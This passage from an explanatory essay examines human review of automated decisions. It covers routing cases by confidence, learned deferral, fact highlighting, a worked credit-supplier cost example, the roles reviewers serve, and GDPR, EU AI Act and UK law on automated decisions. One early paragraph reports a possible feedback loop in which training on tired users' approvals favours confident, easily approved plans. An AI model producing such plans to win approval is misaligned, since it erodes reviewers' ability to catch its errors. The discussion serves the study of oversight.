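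A low approval rate does not prove that review is useful either, since the bail judges often overrode their algorithm and most of them did worse than it did.

To tell whether a reviewer is tired or the agent has improved, a firm needs to know more about how she reviews. Mitchell and colleagues suggest checking whether she spends less time on each request while her approval rate stays the same, whether she takes no longer over complicated requests than simple ones, whether she stops asking for more information when the stakes rise, and whether she disagrees with the agent less as she tires. These signs can mislead, since people also get faster as they learn a job. A reviewer who rushes at the end of a long shift but not at the start is more likely to be rushing because she is tired than because she is experienced.

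Developers often use people's reactions to train and evaluate AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues warn that if developers count a tired user's approval as a success, training may favour confident, simplified plans that are easy to approve, which would further weaken the next user's review. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure it.

More direct evidence comes from planting known errors among the outputs and counting how many the reviewer catches. This tests her attention and her skill at finding the kinds of error that somebody thought to plant, but it can't test her private information. The supplier could put a miscalculated credit limit in the account manager's queue to see whether she notices, but it couldn't plant a mistake about a contract that only she has heard of.

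## Which cases should go to a person, and how should the review be run?

An account manager with 840 credit decisions to make a day only has time to read the screen, while one with 60 has time to call a customer. Few firms can afford a call about every decision, so they need routing, a way to choose which cases go to a person and which are left to the system.

### Routing by the system's own confidence

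Many systems attach a probability to each answer, and the simplest rule is to send a person the cases where that probability is low. Let c be the cost of sending a case to a person, as a fraction of the cost of a mistake. If an answer has a probability p of being right, deciding automatically has an expected cost of 1 − p on the same scale, so the system should decide alone only when p is at least 1 − c. If a mistake costs the electrical supplier £1,000 and a review costs £20, c is 0.02 and p must be at least 0.98. This assumes that the reviewer is never wrong, unless the firm includes the expected cost of her mistakes in c.

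In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) tested ways of dividing work between people and an AI in an online fact-checking experiment. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and gave people the uncertain ones, along with the AI's prediction.

A high score from an AI checker doesn't always mean that an answer is right. Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, studied a workflow in which one AI component answers questions about financial reports and another scores the answers and returns weak ones for another try. Simple rules that released answers after consistently high scores either broke the 5% limit on errors or automated at most 1.30% of the questions. Requiring a higher score doesn't guarantee fewer errors, because the workflow may then reject a good answer and release a later, worse one.

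Cho and Sun propose a pilot in which experts check answers before the firm relies on the scores. For each pilot question, they pick a passing score at random, run the workflow until an answer passes, and ask an expert whether it is right. A release rule qualifies only if it made so few errors in the pilot that a true error rate of 5% or more is unlikely. They then choose the qualifying rule that automates the most work. For one rule chosen in advance, 59 correct answers in a row would be enough at the usual 5% significance level, since a workflow with a 5% error rate would do that less than 5% of the time. Comparing many rules takes more evidence, because a bad one may pass by luck.

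As experts checked more answers, the share of questions answered automatically rose from 2.50% to 24.17%, with errors in about 1.20% of the released answers. Three-quarters of the questions still went to people. The guarantee also covers only errors that the checkers can recognise. If an answer is wrong because of something only an account manager knows, any other checker in the pilot will mark it as correct.

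### Learned deferral

Some cases are hard for everyone, and a firm gains nothing by passing them to a person who would also be guessing. Learned deferral is a method in which a model predicts when a person will do better than the system. In the version by Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, developers train the model on past cases for which they have the record, the right answer and an expert's answer. "Defer to the expert" becomes one more answer that the model can choose. The ideal rule is to defer when

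max P(Y = y | X) ≤ P(M = Y | X),

where X is the record, Y the right answer and M the expert's answer. The left side is the probability that the system's best answer is right, and the right side is the chance that the expert is right about a case with that record.

For example, the system should keep a case if it is 55% sure and managers get only half of such cases right. It should pass a case to a manager if it is 95% sure but managers are right 99% of the time. If the expert charges a fee, consulting her is worthwhile only if it reduces the expected loss by more than the fee (*A Query Is Not a Commitment*, 2026). When a mistake costs £1,000, a gain of four percentage points in accuracy saves £40 on average, which justifies a £20 review, but a gain of one point saves only £10.

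Mozannar and Sontag train a model together with the rule that decides which cases go to a person. Suppose managers judge large customers perfectly, and the supplier's model is too simple to fit both large and small customers. A model trained on all customers first may do badly on both groups. If developers train it together with the deferral rule, the system can send large customers to the managers, and the model can be fitted to the small ones.

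*A Bandit Model for Human-Machine Decision Making with Private Information and Opacity* (2020) points out that learned deferral assumes a fixed human decision maker who does not learn. A manager may improve with experience, or get worse when her queue doubles, but the model will keep routing cases based on how she performed in the training data.

### Why a confident answer may need a person

Confidence and learned deferral both use a case's record to decide whether a person should review it. Suppose two distributors have identical ledgers, each with two late payments, and the system is 99% sure that it should refuse them more credit. One of them has just won a large contract that only its account manager knows about. The contract is not in the record, so it cannot affect the system's confidence. Because the records match, a rule that uses only the record must send both distributors to a person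 or neither.

Mozannar and Sontag acknowledge that it is hard to know when to defer without seeing the expert's extra information. Learned deferral can partly solve this problem. If the record shows which customers get a weekly call, a model can learn that managers tend to be right about those customers. It can then send all their cases for review, but it still can't pick out the customer with the contract.

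Using several models doesn't solve this, because models trained on similar data can make the same mistakes. When eight models all reported a collapsed lung, radiologists could still rule it out for some patients. Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern for two other chest conditions, and for the escape-room photographs where the algorithms all predicted that a group had succeeded. If radiologists had been sent only the images on which the models disagreed, they would not have seen such X-rays.

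Handing the whole case to a person can also waste the system's information. Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *To Ask or Not to Ask*, construct an example that is easy to adapt to credit. Suppose there are four possible actions, and the right one depends on whether a customer's orders are rising and whether it has enough cash. The system has data only on the orders, the manager knows only about the cash, and all four combinations are equally common. Each can narrow the choice to two actions but then has to guess, so each is right half the time. No rule for choosing which of them decides can do better. But if the system gets the cash information from the manager and combines it with the orders, it is right every time.

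The example exaggerates the problem, because a real manager can usually read the order history herself. It still gives a good reason to ask reviewers for a fact instead of a verdict when they combine evidence badly, like the radiologists who counted the same X-ray twice. If a firm can review only 15% of cases, Pugnana and colleagues' rule is to ask about the 15% where the answer should reduce expected loss most. The firm has to estimate that reduction from the record too, so the rule can still miss the distributor with the contract.

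Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, also divide the case into parts. Their rule favours asking a person the questions on which the AI's score leaves much of the human judgement unexplained, if the unexplained part helps predict the outcome. A large gap between the AI's score and the person's isn't enough. If an AI always scores novelty two points higher than a person would, software can subtract two without asking anybody.

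In a test on up to 3,408 papers submitted to a machine-learning conference, the rule chose three of ten aspects for human judgement. With those three judgements, the average error in predicting a paper's review score was within 0.013 of the error with all ten. But a language model had extracted the judgements from existing human reviews, which probably made the results too favourable. The rule also chose the same aspects for every paper, so a fixed form with three questions would have worked as well in this case.

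### What it costs to review everything

An invented example shows how much the choice of cases matters. The supplier makes 10,000 credit decisions a year. Private information should change 200 of them (2%), and each correct change is worth £1,500. A review costs £20. Reviewers find 60% of the decisions that should change and wrongly overturn 1% of the rest, losing £1,000 each time. The supplier can review every decision or choose 1,500 that include 140 of the 200 that should change.

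| Step | Review all 10,000 | Review 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that should change | 200 | 140 |
| Found by reviewers (60%) | 120 | 84 |
| Gain at £1,500 each | £180,000 | £126,000 |
| Cost of reviews at £20 each | −£200,000 | −£30,000 |
| Wrongly overturned (1% of the rest) | 98 | 13.6 |
| Loss at £1,000 each | −£98,000 | −£13,600 |
| **Net result** | **−£118,000** | **+£82,400** |

When reviewers see every case, about 55% of their overrides are right, and only 40% need to be right for the overrides to break even, given what right and wrong ones are worth. The supplier still loses money because it pays for 9,800 reviews of decisions that were already correct. Even if reviewers found all 200 wrong decisions, it would gain only £2,000.

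The most important assumption is that the 1,500 cases contain 140 of the 200. A random 1,500 would contain about 30, and reviewing them would lose £17,700. The supplier needs at least 50 to make a profit. Its other assumptions have more room for error. If reviewers did get 140 such cases, the gain would disappear only if they found fewer than 21% of them or wrongly overturned more than 7% of the rest.

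If private facts are as common among confident decisions as among uncertain ones, routing cases by confidence will find them no more often than choosing cases at random. It may still be worth doing to catch the system's ordinary mistakes, which this calculation leaves out.

### Other ways to choose the cases

A firm can choose which cases to send to a person by how much is at stake. *RAIUC04-BP02 Identify human oversight opportunities*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, recommends looking for points where errors could have significant consequences or human expertise is especially valuable. In the calculation, review breaks even when the decision should change in 3.3% of the cases sent to a person. If all the gains and losses were ten times larger, this would fall to 1.3%, because the review would still cost £20. It can't fall below about 1.1% however large the sums, because the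 losses from reviewers' mistakes would grow too.

A firm can route cases by type, based on what it has learned about where its people do well. The slider experiment found no clear benefit from discretion over listed companies, and merchants at the parts retailers helped mainly with growing products. *Human-AI Collaboration via Conditional Delegation* (2022) studied this approach in content moderation, with people exercising control before deployment instead of reacting to each output. A credit manager could let the system decide alone on listed companies and send her every new private distributor. She would need to update the case types she reviews as the business changed.

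A random sample helps the supplier estimate how common private information is, though it is a poor way to find it. Reviewing 500 random cases would lose the supplier about £5,900 on average and turn up about six decisions that should change. Six in 500 is a rough estimate, compatible with a true rate of about 0.4% to 2.6%, and it leaves out whatever the reviewers missed. But the sample includes high-confidence, low-value decisions that no other rule would have sent to a person. The supplier can also compare the sample with the cases it chose on purpose to see whether its routing works.

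The most direct method is to let a reviewer or customer who has a new fact ask for a review. The account manager could then flag the distributor's case the day she heard about its contract, however confident the system was. The supplier could also ask its managers one question about every case, such as "Do you know anything about this customer that isn't on file?" At £1 per case, this would cost £10,000. If the answers picked out the 1,500 cases in the calculation, the supplier would still be £72,400 ahead.

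This method misses people who know something but stay silent, and customers who leave without complaining. It also attracts people who want a different answer, including sales staff whose bonus depends on the order. The supplier can limit this by asking for a fact somebody could check, just as a lender can to limit favouritism.

### Recommendations and highlighted facts

The reviewer usually sees a recommendation, such as "refuse", perhaps with a risk score. This may help less than it seems to. In the fact-checking experiment, once the AI alone decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its predictions on the others brought negligible further benefit. People gave the predictions too little weight, mainly because they overrated their own information. Agarwal and colleagues also found that people made less effort when the AI looked confident. That is a particular risk in a case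 like the distributor's, where the system is sure of its answer but a new fact has sent the case to a person.

A system doesn't have to advise on every case. *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022) proposes giving advice only when it is likely to help. McLaughlin and Spiess (2024) used a simulated hiring task to study designs that sometimes give no recommendation.

Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, go further and drop the recommendation. In their model, an algorithm reads the whole file and shows the reviewer a few facts chosen for each case. The reviewer can check these facts and combine them with what she already knows. For example, "two late payments in March" may remind the account manager of the damaged goods, but "refuse: 14% risk" would not.

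Much depends on how the reviewer interprets the choice of facts. An algorithm uses a rule σ to choose the set of facts I that she sees from all the facts X in a file. Guo and Spiess call a reader naive if she takes the shown facts at face value and forms the belief P(X | X_I). A sophisticated reader also considers why the algorithm chose them, and forms the belief P(X | X_I, σ(X) = I).

Suppose a third of customers are short of cash, a third have a disputed invoice, and a third have neither problem. For a customer with neither, the algorithm shows "not short of cash". A naive reader raises her estimate of a dispute from one in three to one in two. Her total squared error across the two questions rises from 0.22 to 0.25, even though the fact she was shown is true and relevant. If she knew that the algorithm always shows a problem when there is one, she would realise that the customer had neither.

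Guo and Spiess simulated highlighting with survey data on 1,521 homes around Minneapolis. The reader had to estimate each home's value and other features. A reader who saw nothing had an error of 1.

| What the simulated reader saw | Error |
|---|---|
| The same ten facts for every home | 0.39 |
| One fact chosen for each home | 0.39 |
| Ten facts chosen for each home | 0.16 |
| All 43 facts | 0.24 |

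One well-chosen fact was about as useful as ten standard ones, and ten chosen facts were better than the whole file. However, equations stood in for human readers. The algorithm also had each home's market value when it chose the facts, so it could pick those that would move the reader towards the right answer. A credit system has to choose before anyone knows who will default, so its choices would probably have a smaller advantage over showing the whole file. Readers that also used the choice of facts as evidence did slightly worse on the real data, apparently because the real homes didn't fit their statistical model.

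A designer seldom knows what private information reviewers have. Guo and Spiess prove that, for sophisticated reviewers, the rule that works best when reviewers have no private information also gives the best worst-case result when they might have some. The proof doesn't extend to naive reviewers, who may be more common.

### Asking only for what the system lacks

Experiments support showing reviewers which facts the system has used. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, which raised the error by 20% to 61%. For example, if the algorithm predicts sales of 1,000 and a manager knows about an order for 200 more, the best forecast may be 1,200. But if she misreads the sales history and estimates 900, adds the order and averages her 1,100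 with the algorithm's 1,000, she gets 1,050, which includes only half of the order and also half of her error.

Telling participants which inputs the algorithm used cut the error by 25%, even though they couldn't see how it worked. Persuading them to depart from the algorithm only on the basis of their private information cut the error by 34%. *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* recommends building this restriction into the question. The firm asks the manager how far the algorithm should adjust for information it hasn't used, rather than for a forecast, and the manager might answer "add 200". The paper proves in a simplified model that asking for an adjustment gives better predictions when people's judgements contain random error.

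The approach works because it reduces the overlap between what the reviewer and the system contribute. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) argues that a firm should consider this overlap as well as the AI's ability when deciding whether to use a person, an AI or both. In an interview with MIT IDE, a research initiative, the economist Alex Moehring suggests training AI tools to focus on information that people aren't already using.

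Routinely asking reviewers to judge before they see the output is harder to recommend. In the heart-sound trial, answering first did not protect people from a failing AI, and the group that did so performed worse at the end. It is still useful on a sample of cases, because the firm needs independent judgements to test whether reviewers have knowledge that the system lacks.

### Time, authority and a written reason

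Selective routing can improve reviews by leaving more time for each one. At £60 an hour, a £20 review lasts 20 minutes, and 1,500 of them take 500 hours. If the same staff had to review all 10,000 decisions in those hours, they would have three minutes for each. The case for 20 minutes is based more on common sense than on measurement, since the peak-hour effect among the Chinese loan officers did not hold up. Extra time probably helps most when the reviewer can use it to find out more about the case.

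A reviewer needs the authority to act on what she finds. A legal commentary published by Mondaq points out that approval before an action can prevent harm, while review afterwards can only detect or repair it. The commentary also advises firms to keep evidence that a review took place, since a recorded approval may not show what the reviewer considered.

The most useful evidence for an override is a written reason that names the fact behind it. "Commercial judgement" gives a colleague nothing to check later. A better entry would be "Both late payments concerned damaged goods; photographs received 4 March; warehouse manager can confirm." An account manager who has no such fact to write down may realise that she has no good reason to override.

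The evidence for requiring reviewers to give reasons is indirect. The Chinese loan officers' informative comments were associated with better lending decisions, but the lender did not randomly require some officers to give reasons, so the facts in the comments may have made the difference, rather than the act of writing them. A firm that asks for reasons only for overrides also makes it easier to approve the automated decision than to override it. Asking for a short reason on some approvals too can reduce that effect.

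### Turning overrides into rules

After a year, the supplier can group the reasons by the fact involved. Suppose disputed invoices account for 80 of the 200 decisions that should change, including 56 of the 140 in the reviewed group. The supplier should add a field to the record that marks each invoice as disputed or not. It can then turn the exception into a rule by counting only late payments on undisputed invoices.

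If the new rule gets all 80 right, it is worth £120,000 a year, including the cases that reviewers never saw or failed to spot. The 56 disputed cases no longer need review. Reviewers now find 60% of the other 84, and the net gain from their work falls from £82,400 to £33,120. The supplier as a whole is £70,720 better off, before the cost of the new field. The gain from review falls because the reviewers supplied a rule that replaced part of their work, but a manager who looked only at that gain would think they had become worse.

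Before adopting the rule, the supplier should test it on all past cases, including those that nobody overrode. The overrides show customers who disputed an invoice and deserved more credit, but not those who disputed one and then failed to pay. Some distributors may also start disputing bills they can't pay once they learn that disputed invoices don't count against them, so the supplier might ignore an overdue invoice only if the customer disputed it before the due date and supplied evidence.

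Some facts recur but don't belong in the record, such as contracts that customers mention in confidence. The supplier can treat these as a case type and send a person any request from a customer whose manager has marked the file "ask me first". Other facts may never come up again. For example, a distributor may need more credit because a flood has closed its only road, but a field for floods would then stay empty for years. A person should keep reviewing such cases, and the supplier will keep finding them only if managers and customers can still ask for a review.

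## Is human review a stopgap for weak automation or a function of its own?

When the supplier turned its reviewers' exception for disputed invoices into a rule, the yearly gain from their work fell from £82,400 to £33,120. The supplier could turn other recurring exceptions into rules too. Some people expect this to reduce the gain to zero eventually, at which point the supplier should stop reviewing credit decisions. Others think part of the reviewer's job would remain even if the system were perfect.

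### The case for a stopgap

On the stopgap view, people review automated decisions because systems make mistakes. Crootof and colleagues describe MIDAS, software that Michigan's unemployment agency used to find benefit fraud. It accused people automatically, sent questionnaires to mailboxes that many of them never checked, and began taking money from the wages and tax refunds of those who didn't reply. An audit found that 93% of these automatic accusations were wrong, compared with 44% of those a person had reviewed. After a class action, the state agreed to involve a person in every finding of fraud.

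The two kinds of case may have differed in other ways, so the gap doesn't measure what the reviewers contributed. Either way, a process that wrongly accuses 44% of people is bad, and Michigan would have gained more from software that worked than from human review.

Better software also makes review less useful, and eventually harmful. The supplier's reviewers find 60% of the decisions that should change and wrongly overturn 1% of the rest. If a share e of decisions is wrong, they remove more errors than they add only when

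0.6 × e > 0.01 × (1 − e),

which means that e must be above about 1.6%. With 500 wrong decisions in 10,000, they correct 300 and spoil 95. With 100 wrong decisions, they correct 60 and spoil 99, so the supplier would make fewer mistakes without them even if they worked for nothing. This treats all mistakes as equally costly and assumes that the reviewers stay as good as they were. They may get worse, since people lose practice as a system takes over their work.

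Review can also make decisions less fair. Crootof and colleagues point out that if reviewers routinely adjust decisions to individual circumstances, the system no longer treats like cases alike.

Systems can also use a growing range of information. Recht notes that in 1986 Meehl thought computers could barely recognise printed characters, while language models can now process detailed health records. A human reviewer is therefore no longer needed just to read a doctor's notes.

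### The case for a function of its own

On the second view, human review is a function of its own because it covers what accuracy on the recorded data leaves out. Even a more accurate credit model would have no data on the distributor's unannounced contract. It could not determine how much risk the supplier's owners ought to accept, and nobody could hold it accountable if the debt went bad.

Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that calculates the risk of a treatment on the assumption that the patient can have a blood transfusion if anything goes wrong. The assumption is reasonable for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions. A physician who knows about the refusal has to adjust the estimate, even though the system calculated correctly from its inputs.

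Private information also limits how far better software can reduce the supplier's errors. In the earlier calculation, private facts should change 2% of the supplier's decisions. A system that used the record perfectly would still get those decisions wrong, and that error rate is just above the 1.6% at which review starts to remove more errors than it adds.

The case for human review of decisions about people's lives rests on more than information. An essay in Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, holds that courts and other bureaucracies owe people a chance to plead their case to someone who can understand what the outcome would mean to them, such as the boredom and violence of prison or the hardship of losing benefits. It cites *Morgan v. United States*, an American case that established that the person who hears a case must also decide it. On this view, a court that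 lets a machine sentence a defendant denies him something it owes him, even if the sentence is correct. The argument is weaker for a company that wants a higher credit limit, because a company can't feel shame or fear, though its owner can.

The view that human review has a function of its own gets less support than it seems to from an older argument for judging people individually. Recht quotes the psychologist Gordon Allport, who wrote in 1942 that if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent from a broken home has an 80% chance of reoffending. But Allport added that if we knew all the causes in the delinquent's case, we could predict his behaviour perfectly. He was therefore objecting to decisions made with too little information, and his objection would not apply to a system that had enough.

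### Testing the five contributions

The account manager could catch a misapplied rule, supply a missing fact, see that a rule defeats its purpose, choose between aims, or answer for the decision. To find out which of these depend on the system's weaknesses, suppose first that the system applied every policy correctly and made the best predictions the recorded data allow. Then suppose it also had all the private information, including what customers had told managers in confidence.

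| Contribution | No errors on the record | All private information as well |
|---|---|---|
| Catching a misapplied rule | Gone | Gone |
| Supplying a missing fact | Remains | Gone |
| Seeing that a rule defeats its purpose | Remains if the purpose is unwritten | Gone if anyone knows the purpose |
| Choosing between aims | Remains | Remains until someone makes the choice |
| Answering for the decision | Remains | Remains |

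The third contribution depends on what counts as an error. For example, a system applying a late-payment policy might refuse a distributor that withheld money for damaged goods. If the policy states that it exists to exclude customers who can't or won't pay what they owe, the refusal is an error by the policy's own written purpose. If the credit director knows the purpose but never wrote it down, the system receives it in the second step. If nobody ever decided what the policy was for, more information won't help, and someone has to choose between aims.

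That choice can remain even when all the facts are known. Suppose the system estimates that a higher limit for the distributor would bring £15,000 in extra profit and a 10% chance of losing £100,000, which is an expected loss of £10,000. A supplier with plenty of cash should raise the limit. A supplier that would struggle to survive the loss might count each pound lost as two, making the expected loss equivalent to £20,000, and refuse. Both have the same information and forecast. The system could predict which answer the directors would give, but if they have never considered the question, it would be making the choice for them.

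Responsibility also passes both tests, since even a correct decision needs someone to defend it. But that person does not need to have reviewed the case. The supplier's finance director could answer for every decision the system makes, as she already does for decisions that clerks make under her policies. Likewise, the directors could decide once a year how heavily to weigh large losses and let the system apply that weighting.

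This weakens the second position as a defence of human-in-the-loop review. The position shows that people have to set the aims and take responsibility, but they can often do both without looking at each case beforehand. Case-by-case review is easier to justify when a case raises a conflict that the directors did not foresee. Suppose the distributor is the only local source of parts for a hospital's emergency generators, and refusing credit would interrupt the supply. Weighing sales against losses doesn't settle how much the supplier should risk for the hospital, so someone has to decide that when the case arises. Such cases are probably rare, so they justify a way of referring cases to a person more than they justify reviewing everything.

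### Could a system learn what reviewers know?

Someone who thinks review is a stopgap can also question whether the private information is out of an automated system's reach. A language model can read every email and call note that the supplier keeps. An AI agent could telephone all the supplier's customers each month to ask about new orders, disputed bills and changes in staff, while an account manager with 80 customers has to choose whom to call. The directors could state their aims in ordinary prose, and a language model could apply them to cases that no rule mentions. A company willing to collect the information could then largely build the system described in the second test.

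A field experiment on job interviews supports part of this. For *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) worked with a recruitment firm that randomly assigned 70,000 applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Transcripts showed that the AI interviews drew out more information relevant to hiring. They led to 12% more job offers, and 17% more applicants were still in the job after 30 days. When applicants had a choice, 78% chose the AI, and those with lower test scores were more likely to choose it.

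The experiment is good evidence that an AI system can gather soft information by talking to people. It doesn't show that the system can also do the reviewer's job, because human recruiters read the interviews and made every hiring decision. It therefore supports having software ask the questions and a person weigh the answers. The applicants also wanted to talk, since the interview was their way to get the job, whereas a distributor gains less from telling a supplier's agent about a contract it has promised to keep secret.

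Models can also use information badly when they have it. In the RedlineBench negotiations, models that received a brief on the deal still gave away too much when the brief said that the company had to win the contract. This is a weakness of current models that may improve quickly, rather than a permanent reason for human review.

Confidentiality is harder to overcome. If the distributor tells the manager about the contract on condition that she doesn't write it down, she can use the information herself but can't enter it into the system, even in a record with restricted access. A manager can leak a secret too, but a system that stores such secrets could accidentally send ten thousand customers' secrets to the wrong address.

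Customers may also lie when they know their answers affect their credit. Suppose one customer in ten has won a large new contract, and all of them report it. If a fifth of the others falsely claim to have won one, every 100 customers will produce 10 true claims and 18 false ones, so only about 36% of the claims are true. If the supplier asks for a signed copy of the contract and only one in 50 of the others is willing to forge it, about 85% of the claims are true. An agent can ask for this evidence as easily as a manager can. The manager may still notice an evasive answer or hear a different story from the distributor's warehouse staff. But if her bonus depends on sales, she has her own reason to misreport, which an agent without a bonus lacks.

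Customers may learn more easily what to say to an agent that asks everyone the same questions. They can use chatbots to prepare answers, much as borrowers can to polish loan applications. A supplier that relied entirely on conversations between two machines would need to check more of the answers it received.

People's willingness to confide depends on the subject and on what might happen to the information. The employee who told a supplier about his delayed pay cheques might have told a chatbot too, especially if he was too embarrassed to tell a person. He might also have worried about who would read the transcript. The interview experiment shows that people will talk to an AI about their qualifications, but this is weak evidence about whether they will tell it that their employer is running out of money.

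The reply holds for much of what reviewers know today. Facts that somebody has written down, or would tell anyone who asked, are a temporary reason for review, but secrets that people share only with someone they trust are a more lasting one. Nobody knows how many commercial decisions depend on such secrets.

### Advice that clients are readier to follow

A person may add value even without improving the decision. In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) tested this with one of Germany's largest savings banks, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. The experiment's two stages separated the quality of the advice from customers' willingness to follow it.

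In the first stage, the researchers trained an AI model on more than a million past loans to predict defaults from seven facts, including the borrower's income and the loan's purpose. On new loans it was right 73% of the time. They then asked 27 experienced bankers to judge ten loans each, first alone and then with the AI's risk rating. The bankers had the final say and earned money for correct recommendations. Their final recommendations matched the AI's in 70% of cases, so they used their own judgement. They were three percentage points less accurate than the AI alone, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

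The bankers therefore didn't clearly harm the advice, but they didn't improve it either. They saw the same seven facts as the AI and couldn't speak to the borrowers, so the experiment didn't test whether bankers with private information would have done better.

In the second stage, customers visiting two branches received €100 for each of ten loans, which they could invest or keep. They decided once on their own and again after receiving advice. At least a tenth of them were paid according to one of their decisions. One group heard that the advice came from an AI, and another that it came from a banker working with an AI. A third group got the same advice as the second but heard only about the banker. The analysis covered 130 customers.

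Customers were 15.5 percentage points more likely to follow the advice when they knew a banker had worked with the AI than when it came from the AI alone (margin of error about 6 to 25 points). The advice differed slightly between the two groups, but on the four loans where it was identical, customers still followed it more often when a banker was involved (79% versus 68%). The effect was clearest for the riskier loans.

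Customers who heard only about the banker followed the advice about as often as those who knew about both the banker and the AI. This suggests that they weren't responding to the idea that a person and an AI make a good team. In a later online experiment, Yang and colleagues told all participants that their adviser was right about 70% of the time. They found no evidence that people expected better advice from a banker's involvement, and concluded that it worked mainly through emotional trust.

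Whether this helps customers depends on how often the advice is right when they disagree with it. If the recommendation is yes or no, either the customer or the advice must be right. If the advice is right in 70% of disagreements, persuading customers to switch in 15.5 of every 100 decisions corrects about 11 mistakes and causes about five. If it is right in only 40%, the same number of switches corrects about six mistakes and causes about nine.

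In the experiment, the advice was right for seven of the ten loans, and customers who heard about a banker ended up with more money. Yang and colleagues put the increase at 45%, but they measured payoffs on a logarithmic scale, which gives great weight to the difference between nothing and something. If a default wiped out the whole €100, the same result would mean that about eight more decisions in every 100 avoided a total loss, which is a smaller gain than 45% sounds like.

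The experiment gives some support to the view that human review has a function of its own, because customers' trust in a banker could remain valuable however accurate the AI became. But that trust did not depend on the banker improving the advice. A bank could gain the same trust by having a banker put her name to poor advice, and Yang and colleagues warn that customers could lose out if the AI were unreliable.

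### Nine roles for a person in the loop

Crootof and colleagues list nine reasons why a law might put a person in the loop:

- **Corrective:** to improve the decision, by catching errors, adapting it to the situation or countering bias.
- **Resilience:** to take over when the system fails, or shut it down in an emergency.
- **Justificatory:** to give reasons that make the decision more legitimate.
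- **Dignitary:** to protect the dignity of the people the decision affects.
- **Accountability:** to give others someone to hold liable or to censure.
- **Stand-in:** to serve as proof that somebody has done something about a problem, or to represent other people and human values.
- **Friction:** to slow automated decisions down.
- **Warm body:** to preserve a human job.
- **Interface:** to help users deal with the system.

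One person may have several of these roles. Only the corrective role is directly about making decisions more accurate, and a lawmaker may want a person in the loop even if decisions get worse. The clearest case is friction, as when a company requires a manager to approve large payments so that nobody can empty its account in a minute. A faster reviewer would defeat the purpose because the delay is the benefit.

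The list strengthens the second position, but some of the roles are poor reasons for it. Employing someone to approve decisions she can't affect does little beyond preserving a job. A stand-in may reassure the public without making anyone safer. Crootof and colleagues include such roles because lawmakers have both admirable and less admirable motives. They argue that nobody can tell whether adding a person has worked without first deciding what the person is for.

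"Humans in the Loop" also warns of the MABA-MABA trap, named after an old way of dividing work into what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". Lawmakers fall into it when they see that an algorithm is bad at something, such as handling unusual cases, and add a person who is supposed to be good at it. This ignores the new problems that arise when the two work together, such as a reviewer having to stay alert for hours while almost nothing goes wrong.

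### What the law asks for

European data protection law comes closest to treating review as a right whatever the system's accuracy. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. None of this depends on showing that the system made a mistake. But the right belongs only to living individuals, so the distributor would not have it if it were a company.

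In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice made the right harder to avoid. A German bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, gave her a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that the bank made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender relied heavily on it. A firm therefore can't avoid Article 22 just by adding an employee to the process if the score largely determines the outcome.

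The EU's AI Act focuses more on preventing harm. Its stated aim for human oversight is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk AI systems, such as those that assess job applicants or creditworthiness, so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override that output and stop the system, and the article mentions automation bias. For systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, two people must usually confirm a match before anyone acts on it. This oversight is mainly error correction in a broad sense, and Article 14 doesn't give applicants the right to have a person reconsider their case.

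The EU has since postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for systems in areas such as hiring and credit, and from August 2027 to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In the opinion piece *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody explains exactly how companies should meet the requirement or who the overseer is. Article 14 is more specific about what overseers must be able to do, but it leaves companies to find people who can do it. McClune thinks many will use someone they already had, including former senior staff who return as contractors to supervise the software that replaced them.

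Britain's earlier rule, which closely resembled the EU's, largely prohibited significant decisions made solely by automated means, according to Freshfields' *UK data reforms unpacked*. The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* replaced it. Erskine-Fox (2026), in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". According to Public Law Project's *Written evidence for the Data (Use and Access) Bill Public Bill Committee*, the change removes people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them without meaningful human involvement, except where the decision uses "special category" data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

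Under the new test, a decision is solely automated if it involves "no meaningful human involvement". The Act's part on *Data protection and privacy* requires organisations that make such decisions to tell people about them and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. These safeguards also apply however accurate the system is, so human review is still a right under British law, but for most decisions it is now a right to request review after the decision has been made.

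*Humans in the lead* (2026), by LOTI and Shoosmiths, explains that human review has two functions in British law. Meaningful human involvement before a decision is made keeps it outside the rules on solely automated decisions, while human intervention afterwards helps the organisation comply with them. Organisations therefore have a reason to claim that their reviewers are meaningfully involved. LOTI and Shoosmiths say that review must be timely, competent and more than a token gesture. An account manager who confirms 840 decisions a day would be unlikely to meet that standard. Ministers can specify what counts as meaningful involvement, so the test could become stricter or looser without a new Act.

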